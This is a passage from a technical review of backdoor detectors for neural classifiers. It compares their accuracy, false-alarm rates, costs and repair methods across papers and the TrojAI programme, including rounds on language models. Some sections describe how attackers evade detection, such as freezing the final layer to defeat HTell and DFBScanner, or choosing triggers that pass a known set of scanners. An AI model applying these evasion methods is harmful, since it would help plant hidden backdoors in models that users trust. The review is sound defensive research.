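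On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 98 per cent of backdoored models when the trigger worked on every class except the target, and 85 per cent when it worked on a single source class. These are averages over five triggers: a chessboard, a change to one pixel, two kinds of patch and a blended noise patch. A detection counted only if MM-BD also identified the right target class. MM-BD can detect single-source backdoors without scanning all 90 pairs of classes, a clear advantage over most trigger inversion. In smaller tests, it detected all ten models with WaNet's warp and eight of ten with input-aware triggers. For clean-label attacks, it detected more models when the attack was stronger, from one of ten at an attack success rate of 11 per cent to all ten at 94 per cent.

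A threshold of 0.05 should flag 5 per cent of clean models, but MM-BD flagged 11.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, probably because nine margins are too few to fit a distribution well. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but also reduced the detection rate from 91.3 to 82.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, where there are 99 margins to fit, MM-BD flagged none of 30 clean models.

A clean model can also have one class with an unusually large margin. When Wang and colleagues trained clean models with far more images of lorries than of any other class, MM-BD flagged them. MM-BD can also miss all-to-all attacks, because every class is a target and no normal margins remain for comparison. The margins in these models are still larger than in clean ones, but the defender needs some clean models to know what is normal.

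Because MM-BD does not describe the trigger, it also works on data other than images. It correctly classified all 20 speech-recognition models, half of which were backdoored. It did less well on models for point clouds, which are sets of points that describe a three-dimensional shape. It caught seven of ten backdoored point-cloud models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that clean point-cloud models often have natural triggers.

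MM-BD did much worse in later tests by Yu and colleagues, who compared earlier detectors with their own, HTell. It identified 35.1 per cent of 1,350 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19.4 per cent of 232 clean ones. The wider range of architectures and attacks in these tests doesn't fully explain the weaker results, because MM-BD caught only eight of 32 patch-backdoored ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10, the same architecture and dataset as in its own main tests. Training choices may affect a model's margins as much as a backdoor does.

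### BAN: noise in the weights

The detector in *BAN* disturbs the model instead of its inputs. Noise in ordinary neurons should scatter the model's errors over many classes. In a backdoored model, some neurons form a shortcut to the target class, so disturbing them should send many images there. The detector takes four steps:

1. Multiply the weights of each neuron by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. Choose δ and ξ within a fixed limit so that the model makes as many errors as possible on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.3, and the search takes 30 gradient steps.
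2. Find a mask m of the benign features in the original model, using the formula from BTI-DBF with the added penalty on the mask's size.
3. Run clean images through the noisy model, but pass only the suspect features, weighted by 1 − m, to the final layer.
4. Count the predictions for each class. If the errors gather in one class, report a backdoor with that class as the target.

The noise alone can reveal a backdoor, but the results varied a lot between random starts. The mask strengthens the effect by removing the features that would keep the prediction correct. Under this procedure, a small four-layer network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 images to the target class when it had a patch backdoor and 419 when it was clean.

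Across three architectures and five attacks on CIFAR-10, *BAN* reports an average accuracy of 97.22 per cent, with no false alarms on 60 clean models. On Tiny-ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it caught all 40 models with warp or input-aware backdoors and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. The defender needs a set of clean images about 1 per cent the size of the training set, and has to choose the limit on the noise. *BAN* used 0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.1 on the ImageNet subset, because too much noise destroys the model whether or not it has a backdoor.

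### Unlearning a class before looking for its trigger

*UMA* (unlearning-based model ablation; Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) reuses Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern but applies them to an altered model. It makes the model forget each class before searching for that class's trigger, so the search is less likely to settle on a real feature such as an airplane's wing.

For each class, UMA retrains a copy of the model until images of that class score no higher for the class than other images do. To damage any backdoor as little as possible, it keeps the outputs for the other classes close to the original model's and freezes the first 40 to 50 per cent of the layers. It then searches for a small mask and pattern that still make the copy predict the forgotten class. If the copy can no longer recognise an airplane but a small pattern still makes it predict "airplane", the pattern probably works through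 a backdoor.

Some ordinary features survive the unlearning, so UMA adds a second check. It trains a rough clean model from scratch on the defender's own data and tests the recovered pattern on it. If the pattern makes this model misclassify at least 30 per cent of the images, UMA discards it as a probable natural trigger.

Zhao and colleagues tested UMA on 1,000 models from a 2022 detection competition, whose organisers had kept the backdoored models close to clean ones to make them harder to detect. UMA's accuracy was 86.6 per cent, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.91. The competition's backdoors used only patches and blends. A further test covered large patches, reflections, filters, composite triggers and changes to the image's spatial frequencies. Average accuracy in that test was 89.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 96.2 per cent on traffic signs.

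The contribution of each part depended on the trigger. This table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Full method | Without the check on a clean model | Without the check or the unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 88% | 81% | 69% |
| Composite | 83% | 85% | 55% |
| Reflection | 84% | 78% | 54% |
| Filter | 97% | 87% | 91% |
| Frequency | 95% | 90% | 57% |

For the frequency attack, unlearning raised accuracy from little better than chance to 90 per cent, although a mask and pattern cannot reproduce its trigger. The search must have found a substitute that was hard to distinguish from natural triggers until unlearning removed the ordinary features. For filters, the search already worked well on the original model. Changing the model that a detector searches can therefore make the detector less dependent on the trigger mechanism, while keeping a simple formula for the trigger.

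### Detectors that read only the end of the network

Two detectors from May 2026 examine only the last part of a classifier. HTell feeds many random vectors into this part, averages the probability given to each class, and reports a backdoor if the highest average exceeds a threshold. The vectors' values must span a similar range to those of real features. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, HTell identified 99.1 per cent of backdoored ResNet18 models but only 62.5 per cent of EfficientNet models, whose features can be negative. Drawing the values from a normal distribution raised the EfficientNet rate to 96.8 per cent.

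*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DFBScanner, which detects backdoors from the weights and biases of a model's final layer, without running the model. It computes up to 62 statistics, such as each class's average weight, the length of its weight vector and its bias, and combines them into one score per class. It then compares these scores with the average scores for clean models. If they differ too much, DFBScanner reports a backdoor, along with the class that has the highest score. It identified 97.22 per cent of 4,320 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.19 per cent of 382 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model.

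Like HTell, DFBScanner needs example models to set its threshold, and these tests used 864 backdoored and 160 clean ones. A defender with a large collection of models may be able to do without examples by looking for models unlike the rest, but only if most of the collection is clean. When Yu and colleagues tried this on 54 backdoored models mixed with the 382 clean ones, DFBScanner found 51 of the 54 and raised no false alarms.

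The narrow focus also makes both detectors easy to evade. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its final layer and plant the backdoor in the earlier ones. Against this attack, HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 per cent on traffic signs, and DFBScanner's fell to 11.7 and 2.5 per cent. Feeding HTell's random vectors in one block earlier restored its rates to 92.1 and 89.3 per cent, but an attacker who expected this could presumably freeze that block too.

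### What a generator adds

The methods differ in what they give the defender besides a verdict and, usually, a target class:

| Detector | Needs besides the model | Reconstructed trigger | Repair method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPA | Ten clean images per class | A separate change for each image | None |
| MM-BD | Nothing | None | Caps on the activations |
| BAN | Clean images | None | Retraining with noisy weights |
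| UMA | Clean images | A mask and pattern | None |
| HTell, DFBScanner | Example models | None | None |
| Detectors with a trained generator | Clean images | A network that can change any image | Several |

Li and colleagues argue that UNICORN's UNets are unnecessary because the model's own features are enough. A backdoored model must contain a space in which the trigger is simple, because it can only respond to a warp or a blend if some layer turns the many different pixel changes into a pattern that later layers detect. CEPA's scores at layer 5 support this for four triggers. The evidence is thin, with one model per attack and no input-aware triggers. Li and colleagues also poisoned nine times as many images for the warp as for the other triggers, which may have made that backdoor easier to find.

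The argument also concerns where to look for agreement between triggered images, which is separate from how to make them. Like CEPA, FeatureRE searches the model's own features, but it makes its images with a UNet. A UNet applies one learned rule to all the images, whereas CEPA can choose every pixel of every change independently. This may explain why CEPA's warp triggers worked less well on new images. A generator can also add the trigger to a new image in a single pass, while CEPA needs another search each time. A generator is therefore more practical for a defender who wants thousands of triggered images, for example to train an input purifier like the one in BTI-DBF.

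A backdoored model can sometimes be repaired without reconstructing the trigger, although repair is often given as the main reason for reconstructing it. MM-BD's repair method puts an upper limit on each neuron's activation. It lowers the limits as far as possible while keeping the logits for clean images nearly the same and accuracy on them above 95 per cent. In the five-feature example, limits of 0.5 on the last two features would change the features of a dog image with the trigger from (2, 0, 1, 6, 4) to (2, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and leave those of a clean dog image unchanged. With 20 clean images per class, the method cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from above 90 per cent to between 1.8 and 12.2 per cent for patches, blends and single-pixel changes. For all-to-all backdoors, it left an average ASR of 1.7 per cent.

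*BAN* repairs a model by retraining it to classify clean images correctly both with and without the harmful noise in its weights. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR to 2.21 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 92.43 per cent. Retraining on images from BTI-DBF's generator gave an ASR of 24.47 per cent and a clean accuracy of 90.71 per cent, though most of the difference in ASR comes from the blended trigger. Ordinary retraining was enough for the warp, input-aware and quantisation backdoors, so the noise helped mainly against patch and blended triggers.

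Repair without a trigger can also fail. Capping activations left the chessboard trigger's ASR above 99 per cent, because that trigger raises internal activations only slightly above normal. Even with 500 images per class, more than half of the triggered images were still classified as the target class. BTI-DBF's unlearning, however, removed a chessboard backdoor in its developers' tests.

A reconstructed trigger also gives the defender evidence to check. If MM-BD flags a model, the owner may reply that the training set contained many lorries, and the margin alone cannot settle the dispute. With a reconstructed trigger, both sides can at least run triggered images through the model and see how much the trigger changes the images and how often it works.

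## Accuracy, false alarms and cost against mechanism-specific detectors

Learned generators catch more filter, warp and input-aware backdoors than detectors built for patches do, but it is less clear how much accuracy they lose in exchange. In the tests reported in the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers, the wider coverage barely reduced accuracy. When another group tested them, both detectors missed more patches than Neural Cleanse did and flagged many more clean models.

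### The developers' tests

In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues compared their detector with ABS, DeepInspect, K-Arm and TABOR. K-Arm runs Neural Cleanse's search on the most promising classes first, and TABOR penalizes oversized or cluttered triggers in that search. In the UNICORN paper, Wang and colleagues also included Neural Cleanse and a topological method that favors triggers with few separate pieces.

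Both papers used ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of models flagged out of 20 in each column. A dash means the paper did not include that attack.

| Detector | Clean models | Patch | Filter | Warp | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 19 | 2 | 8 | – |
| K-Arm | 0 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Topological | 1 | 18 | 4 | 9 | – |
| ABS | 0 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
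| DeepInspect | 2 | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| FeatureRE | 1 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| UNICORN | 1 | 19 | 20 | 18 | – |

K-Arm's accuracy across clean and backdoored models was 100 per cent for patches, 50 per cent for filters and 72.5 per cent for warps. UNICORN scored 95 per cent for patches, 97.5 per cent for filters and 92.5 per cent for warps. K-Arm scored 50 per cent for filters because it called every model clean in a test where half of them were. TABOR did no better overall. In the UNICORN paper, it detected all 20 models with patch backdoors, but only five with filter backdoors and three with warp backdoors, and it wrongly flagged three clean models.

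The two papers are not independent evidence. They come from the same group, and K-Arm's counts for patches, filters and warps are identical in both papers, so the tests probably share models. Each detector in the UNICORN paper also has the same number of false alarms for all three attacks, which suggests that the three tests used the same 20 clean models. If so, UNICORN raised one false alarm on 20 models, rather than three on 60.

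A mismatch between the detector's assumption and the attacker's trigger does not always make the detector useless. Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and the topological method each caught eight or nine of the 20 warp backdoors, although none of them can represent a warp. The success rates of the reconstructed triggers on new images show the same partial failure. These figures from Wang and colleagues are also for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the three filters averaged:

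| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | TABOR | Topological | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 89.47% | 94.57% | 92.48% | 99.61% |
| Blend | 90.75% | 88.24% | 90.32% | 91.74% | 99.74% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 89.69% | 91.32% | 86.93% | 89.33% | 99.17% |
| Filters | 68.34% | 67.25% | 67.24% | 69.35% | 96.20% |
| Warp | 61.90% | 62.50% | 64.86% | 62.06% | 99.95% |
| Quantisation | 55.83% | 59.84% | 49.01% | 60.18% | 99.33% |

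The four older methods do well on stripes, even though a mask and pattern can only approximate that trigger. On the other whole-image triggers, these methods lose 20 to 40 percentage points. Their scores are very similar to one another, so refinements to Neural Cleanse's search seem to matter much less than its formula for the trigger.

FeatureRE's advantage on warp backdoors extended to other datasets. It detected nine of ten in digit classifiers and eight of ten in traffic-sign classifiers, compared with five and four for K-Arm. Wang and colleagues also compared it with two classifiers trained on example models. ULP detected one of 20 warp backdoors, while FeatureRE detected 17. The other classifier detected 16 backdoors but flagged four of 20 clean models, while FeatureRE detected 18 with no false alarms. On ImageNet, with sample-specific ISSBA triggers, FeatureRE detected four of five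 backdoored models and flagged none of five clean ones.

### The same detectors tested by another group

The experiments in *BAN* used more attacks and three architectures: ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121. Added together, the results cover 60 clean CIFAR-10 models and 60 models with each type of backdoor. BTI-DBF* is the version with the added penalty on its mask. The table again gives the number of models flagged:

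| Detector | Clean models | Patch | Blend | Warp | Input-aware | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| TABOR | 0 | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF* | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse caught 96 per cent of the patch and blend backdoors, compared with 87 per cent for UNICORN and 78 per cent for FeatureRE. For the other three triggers, it caught 24 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for FeatureRE, 77 per cent for UNICORN and 84 per cent for BTI-DBF*. The paper suggests that the newer detectors constrain their searches in ways that favour strong internal features, and that patches leave weaker ones.

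False alarms change the comparison most. UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models as backdoored and FeatureRE a sixth, while Neural Cleanse flagged none. The average accuracies in *BAN*, 78.6 per cent for UNICORN and 60.6 per cent for Neural Cleanse, give false alarms little weight because five sixths of the tested models had backdoors. If clean and backdoored models count equally, UNICORN scores 73.8 per cent, slightly below Neural Cleanse at 76.3 and FeatureRE at 76.8. BTI-DBF* scores 85.8 per cent and is the only one of the three learned generators with a clear lead over Neural Cleanse.

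Changed settings may explain part of the drop. FeatureRE failed even on patches with its default settings, so the *BAN* tests used looser limits, including 1.2 instead of 0.25 for the spread of the features. UNICORN's default settings produced triggers that caused misclassification in every model, including clean ones, so the tests cut its limit on mask size from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues had found that UNICORN's triggers resembled the real ones much less at 1 per cent, so the new setting may have caused it to miss some backdoors.

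The need to change the settings is a weakness, because tuning a detector to separate clean from backdoored models requires models whose status is already known, and a defender with one suspect model has none. Neural Cleanse depends less on such tuning because it compares the classes of one model with each other, while FeatureRE and UNICORN each apply a fixed success-rate threshold to every model.

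Results for the BAN detector should be read with the same caution, because its developers ran the comparison and chose the detector's settings using models similar to those in the test. FeatureRE, UNICORN and the original BTI-DBF all did worse in later tests than in their own papers. When Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL, they measured UNICORN's accuracy on warps at 64.2 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent in the test by UNICORN's developers.

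Detection rates also differ widely between architectures. UNICORN detected 17 of 20 quantisation backdoors in ResNet18 models but only 8 of 20 in DenseNet121. FeatureRE detected all 20 warping backdoors in DenseNet121 and 12 of 20 in VGG16. For traffic signs, *BAN* reports results only on ResNet18, with 20 backdoors of each type. BTI-DBF* detected all the patch and input-aware backdoors, 18 warping backdoors and 14 quantisation backdoors. Neural Cleanse detected all the patch backdoors, no input-aware backdoors, 8 warping backdoors and 13 quantisation backdoors.

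### How much 20 models can settle

One false alarm in 20 clean models is a rate of 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.13 to 24.9 per cent. A test of 20 clean models would have a 2.5 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm if the true rate were at the lower limit, and the same chance of producing one or none if it were at the upper limit.

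| Models flagged | Observed rate | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–17% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1–25% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 0–6% |
| 20 of 60 | 33% | 22–47% |

Tests this small can establish only large differences. K-Arm flagged none of the 20 filter backdoors and UNICORN flagged all of them, which chance cannot explain. But on filters, FeatureRE caught 18 and UNICORN caught 20, which is too close to rank them. K-Arm's lead on patches, 20 to UNICORN's 19, is also too small to show that it is better. The tests are also too small to distinguish a detector with almost no false alarms from one that flags a tenth of all clean models.

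The intervals also hold only if the next models resemble the ones tested. UNICORN flagged one of 20 clean ResNet18 models in its developers' test and, with the same default settings, apparently every clean model in the *BAN* tests. A true false-alarm rate of 25 per cent would almost never produce the *BAN* result. The second group trained its models differently, and this mattered far more than the small sample size. Testing more models trained the same way would narrow the interval but would not make the detector more reliable on models trained differently.

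### When most models are clean

Most tests use at least as many backdoored models as clean ones. Someone who scans downloaded models would expect very few backdoors, so even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false.

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 97 per cent of backdoored models but also flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would catch 97 of the 100 with backdoors and flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 97 of its 5,092 alarms, or about 2 per cent, would be true.

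The next table gives the share of alarms that are true for this detector, for one with UNICORN's overall rates in the *BAN* tests, and for an imaginary one with very few false alarms:

| Backdoors caught | Clean models flagged | 1 in 1,000 backdoored | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 1.9% | 16% | 68% |
| 81% | 33% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 97% | 0.1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector must flag no more than about one in 1,000 clean models for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing that its false alarm rate is that low would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms, and the largest of these comparisons included only 60.

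A scan can still be useful as a first step. With the rates in the first row, a model that passes has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of having a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. The defender can spend more time on the 5 per cent of models that did not pass. A second detector with the same rates would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 2 to about 27 per cent, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. That is doubtful for two methods based on trigger inversion, since a strong natural trigger in a clean model could mislead both.

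### How long a scan takes

Scanning for all-to-one backdoors takes one search per class, or 10 searches for 10 classes and 200 for 200 classes. Scanning for one-to-one backdoors takes one search per ordered pair of classes, or 90 searches for 10 classes and 39,800 for 200 classes. BTI-DBF and BAN do not need a class scan.

This matters little on CIFAR-10 but a great deal on larger tasks. The times for BAN, BTI-DBF and FeatureRE come from *BAN*, and Li and colleagues report the times for CEPA, measured on different hardware.

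| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Larger task |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 56 seconds | 19 minutes (200 ImageNet classes) |
| BTI-DBF | 77 seconds | 97 minutes (200 ImageNet classes) |
| FeatureRE | 5 minutes | Over 400 hours (200 ImageNet classes, estimated) |
| CEPA | About 2 hours | About 40 hours (CIFAR-100, VGG-16) |

BAN was 1.37 times as fast as BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on the ImageNet subset, where BTI-DBF's time excludes pre-training. FeatureRE took about four times as long as BTI-DBF with ten classes and would take about 250 times as long with 200, assuming two hours per class. At two hours per source-target pair, a complete search for one-to-one backdoors among 200 classes would take about nine years. Architecture can also affect running time, since FeatureRE needed 101 minutes for a ten-class DenseNet121 model.

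UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a modest increase given that it also handles filter and warp triggers. On a model with hundreds of classes, the same ratio would mean many extra hours. K-Arm's scheduler could help, since according to Reese and colleagues it cuts scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. However, it must not drop a class too early. In one backdoored model, the trigger for the true target class remained larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round.

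A detector without a generator is not necessarily faster. Li and colleagues call CEPA scalable, but scanning a CIFAR-10 model with it took six times as long as the 20 minutes needed to train one. On CIFAR-100, they also used only two clean images per class instead of the ten used on CIFAR-10. CEPA may have an advantage for one-to-one backdoors, because it optimises each image separately. On CIFAR-10, it has to optimise 900 images whether it scans ten target classes with 90 images each or 90 source-target pairs with ten images each. A detector that trains a generator has to train a new one for every pair.

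### Trigger inversion in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI provides larger tests than the papers on individual detectors, and an outside team ran them on models that the competitors could not see. Several of its image rounds scored detectors on 288 models. Reese and colleagues list the results of trigger inversion in 17 rounds. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5. These are the best scores in each round:

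| Task | Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network traffic | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The median of the 17 scores is 0.93. The list probably overstates the approach's performance, because Reese and colleagues present it as the rounds in which trigger inversion performed acceptably, somewhat more than half of the total. Some entries also did not reconstruct triggers. The reinforcement-learning detector measured how strongly each part of an agent's observations affected its actions, and BAIT, Purdue University's detector for language models, looks for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. BAIT's perfect score in the language-model round is based on 12 test models.

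In image classification, the results depended heavily on which team built the detector. Purdue's entries had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 and those of the research institute SRI between 0.86 and 0.93, while Indiana University's were between 0.61 and 0.71. The second measure, cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always reports a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.69. One Indiana entry ranked the models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than if it had reported 50 per cent for every model.

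An AUC above 0.9 can also leave a defender with many false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.92 a threshold that flags 5 per cent of clean models catches about 63 per cent of backdoored ones. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the share caught to about 14 per cent.

Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often mistook ordinary classification errors, or adversarial changes that also fool clean models, for backdoors. To limit these errors, the organisers built accurate models and made them more resistant to adversarial changes, and the competing teams added filters. Models from outside the competition may not have been built this way, so false alarms could be more common on them.

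According to the report, trigger inversion also needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same target class or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. The image rounds used only polygon and filter triggers, so they are not enough to establish how well mechanism-agnostic detectors work. The results are also listed by team, so FeatureRE and UNICORN have no separate scores, although researchers from the Purdue team developed both.

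### Many specialised scanners instead of one general detector

A narrow assumption can be an advantage when it is correct. ODSCAN, the patch scanner for object detectors, averaged 94 per cent accuracy on 594 models, while six scanners adapted from image classification reached 61 per cent. The contest allowed ten minutes per model. Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds, whereas scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have taken 50 hours on average.

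A defender could therefore run a collection of scanners, each built for one trigger mechanism. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) builds such scanners automatically. It starts from a few captured inputs that contain triggers, separates each trigger from the clean image, and groups the triggers by type. It then builds a scanner that looks for the same type in other models. Like antivirus software that learns from known viruses, BEAGLE can't build a scanner for an attack until somebody has captured examples of it.

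Li and colleagues correctly object that no collection of scanners can cover every possible operation, but a defender may not need a scanner for each one. Neural Cleanse uses a formula for patches and blends, yet it caught more than half of the warps in the *BAN* tests, so a few scanners might cover many mechanisms. The objection is stronger when the attacker studies the collection first. Neural Cleanse missed all 60 input-aware backdoors, and an attacker who knew which scanners the defender used could choose a trigger that gets past all of them.

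False alarms also accumulate. If eight scanners each flag 5 per cent of clean models independently, 34 per cent of clean models will get at least one false alarm. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each scanner can flag only about 0.6 per cent, and the stricter threshold this requires will cause it to miss more backdoors.

A statistical model that learns how to combine the scores could reduce this problem, but this approach had mixed results in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues describe two kinds of regression that combined the scores of many detectors. These combinations often beat the best single detector on the models used to compare entries, but were less reliable on a further set of unseen models. Between the two sets, cross-entropy changed by about 14 per cent on average for the best single detectors, and by 51 and 60 per cent for the combinations. In the question-answering round, one combination's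 cross-entropy went from 0.33 to 0.70, about as bad as answering "50 per cent" every time. The programme's analysts suspect overfitting, partly because many of the detectors gave similar scores. A separate analysis with random forests, which average many small decision trees, had more favourable results, particularly when the detectors came from different teams.

A combination of two detectors may be enough. In the *BAN* tests, Neural Cleanse was strong on patches and blends and raised no false alarms, so a defender could run it alongside a general detector and investigate any model that either one flags. With BTI-DBF* as the general detector, this would have caught at least 267 of the 300 backdoored models, compared with 260 for BTI-DBF* alone, and still flagged only nine of the 60 clean ones. The number caught could be higher, because the published counts do not show whether the two detectors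 missed the same models. The guaranteed gain is small, but it requires only one extra class scan.

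## Backdoors that learned generators miss

In the accuracy figures so far, a detector is right if it flags a backdoored model, even if the trigger it found is not the attacker's. This mismatch is common, and it matters more for some uses than for others. An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect by limiting where the trigger works or by making the features it produces inside the model resemble those of ordinary inputs.

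### A working trigger need not be the attacker's

Xu and colleagues' plot, described earlier, showed that the images FeatureRE and UNICORN reconstructed for an input-aware attack lay far from the real triggered images in feature space. They also measured this distance for several attacks, and fed the reconstructed images to the model to see which class it predicted most often. The table gives the distance on CIFAR-10, where lower is better, and in brackets the share of 50 trials in which the most frequently predicted class was the true target.

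| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.20 (100%) | 22.52 (82%) | 18.34 (100%) | 7.81 (100%) |
| Blend | 6.49 (100%) | 33.10 (92%) | 2.19 (96%) | 1.79 (100%) |
| Warp | 0.41 (16%) | 0.85 (18%) | 0.50 (86%) | 0.15 (100%) |
| Input-aware | 0.09 (18%) | 0.13 (22%) | 0.09 (18%) | 0.03 (100%) |
| Quantisation | 11.75 (16%) | 11.79 (16%) | 12.38 (34%) | 6.38 (98%) |

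BTI-DBF had the smallest distance in every row, but a smaller distance did not always mean finding the target class more often. UNICORN's warps were further from the real ones than Neural Cleanse's, yet they led to the target class far more often. For a patch on traffic signs, UNICORN's distance was 18 times BTI-DBF's, but UNICORN found the target in every trial and BTI-DBF in 94 per cent. Xu and colleagues do not explain this. They also do not report how far a clean image lies from its own triggered version, so a small distance may only mean that the trigger barely moves the features.

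The test puts FeatureRE at a disadvantage because the method inserts an average pattern into the features and never trains its UNet to make the whole model misclassify an image. This may be why it found the target in only 18 per cent of the warp trials, although it detected 18 of 20 warp backdoors in its developers' tests. The same explanation does not apply to UNICORN, whose search does use the whole model's output.

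A search for a trigger may return a change that only resembles it, or features of the target class. Xu and colleagues note that a recovered patch may have the wrong colour, because the network learns the trigger's colour only roughly. Sun and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, when run on a face recogniser, tended to produce a face instead of the trigger.

A substitute trigger is good enough for detection if clean models do not respond to it in the same way. A patch in the wrong colour may meet this condition, but a face does not, because a clean face recogniser would also respond to it.

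Repairing a model requires a more accurate trigger than detecting a backdoor does. Sun and colleagues report that if the defender knows the target class, retraining on random images used as triggers can bring the ASR below 30 per cent. That is a large improvement from triggers that don't resemble the real one, but more than a quarter of attacks could still succeed. Unlearning with a poor trigger can also work less well than retraining without one. *BAN* reports that on a Swin transformer with a patch backdoor, BTI-DBF's unlearning left an ASR of 99.99 per cent, while ordinary retraining on clean images reduced it to 44.07 per cent. Xu and colleagues report a much better result on another transformer, where unlearning left an ASR of 5.65 per cent.

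Fidelity matters most for inspection, because someone who wants to search stored photographs for the trigger, or warn users what to look for, needs the attacker's pattern or a close match.

Sun and colleagues argue that fidelity also improves detection and repair. In six of their tests, the larger the pixel difference between the recovered and real triggers, the higher the ASR left after repair. It rose from 0.04 per cent, at a difference of 0.0026, to 2.60 per cent, at a difference of 0.2897. However, the triggers in the two worst cases were both stripes across the whole image, which may simply be harder to recover and remove.

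### Triggers that work on only one class

A source-specific trigger works only on images from classes the attacker chose. In a ten-class model with one source class, the trigger works on one in nine images outside the target class, or about 11 per cent. FeatureRE requires a success rate above 80 per cent and UNICORN above 90, so a search that mixes images from all classes would reject this trigger even after recovering it perfectly.

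The experiments in *BAN* included 20 CIFAR-10 models with SSDT, an attack that has one source class and a trigger that changes with the image. BTI-DBF* and the BAN detector flagged all 20, while Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none. *BAN* explains that SSDT's backdoor features are hard for other methods to distinguish because they lie close to benign ones. But BTI-DBF* also works by separating the two kinds of feature, and it flagged every model. The class scan seems a likelier cause, because all four detectors that failed use one and the two that succeeded do not.

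FeatureRE might have done better if it had been run as its developers describe. Their algorithm searches each pair of source and target classes separately, whereas the *BAN* tests ran it once per class. UNICORN's result is odd, because a method that flagged six of 20 clean models in the same experiments should have flagged a few SSDT models by mistake. The SSDT models may be harder to fool in general, perhaps because of how the attack trains them.

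### Several triggers for one class

Detection can still work when several triggers lead to the same class, because finding one of them is enough. Repair is harder, because FeatureRE may not flip the features of every trigger.

Wang and colleagues did not test FeatureRE on a model with several independent triggers. The closest case they tested was the input-aware attack, which uses a different pattern for every image. Flipping the marked features reduced its ASR from 92.44 to 0.38 per cent, so FeatureRE can handle varying patterns when they all act through the same features. BTI-DBF should handle independent triggers better because it runs in repeated rounds, but Xu and colleagues tested it on only one attack at a time.

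### Triggers that share features with ordinary images

BTI-DBF has been tested more than any other method on triggers whose features overlap with benign ones. Xu and colleagues used it against a composite backdoor on CIFAR-10 and reduced the attack success rate from 97.10 per cent to 1.88 per cent by unlearning and to 4.50 per cent by purification. They attribute this to the fractional values in BTI-DBF's mask.

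Another experiment used a natural backdoor in a face recogniser, where the trigger is something that already occurs in the photographs. Unlearning and purification each reduced the attack success rate from 99.96 per cent to below 3 per cent. Clean accuracy also fell, from 82.53 per cent to 73.92 after unlearning and 75.54 after purification, possibly because the model also uses the trigger's features to recognise people. These experiments start from a model that the defender already suspects, so they do not show that BTI-DBF would have flagged it.

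The Adap-Blend attack is designed to keep triggered images close to clean ones in feature space. It was easier to detect than SSDT in the *BAN* tests. Of 20 models, Neural Cleanse flagged 18, FeatureRE 17 and TABOR 15, while UNICORN, BTI-DBF* and the BAN detector flagged all 20.

### When the attacker knows the detector

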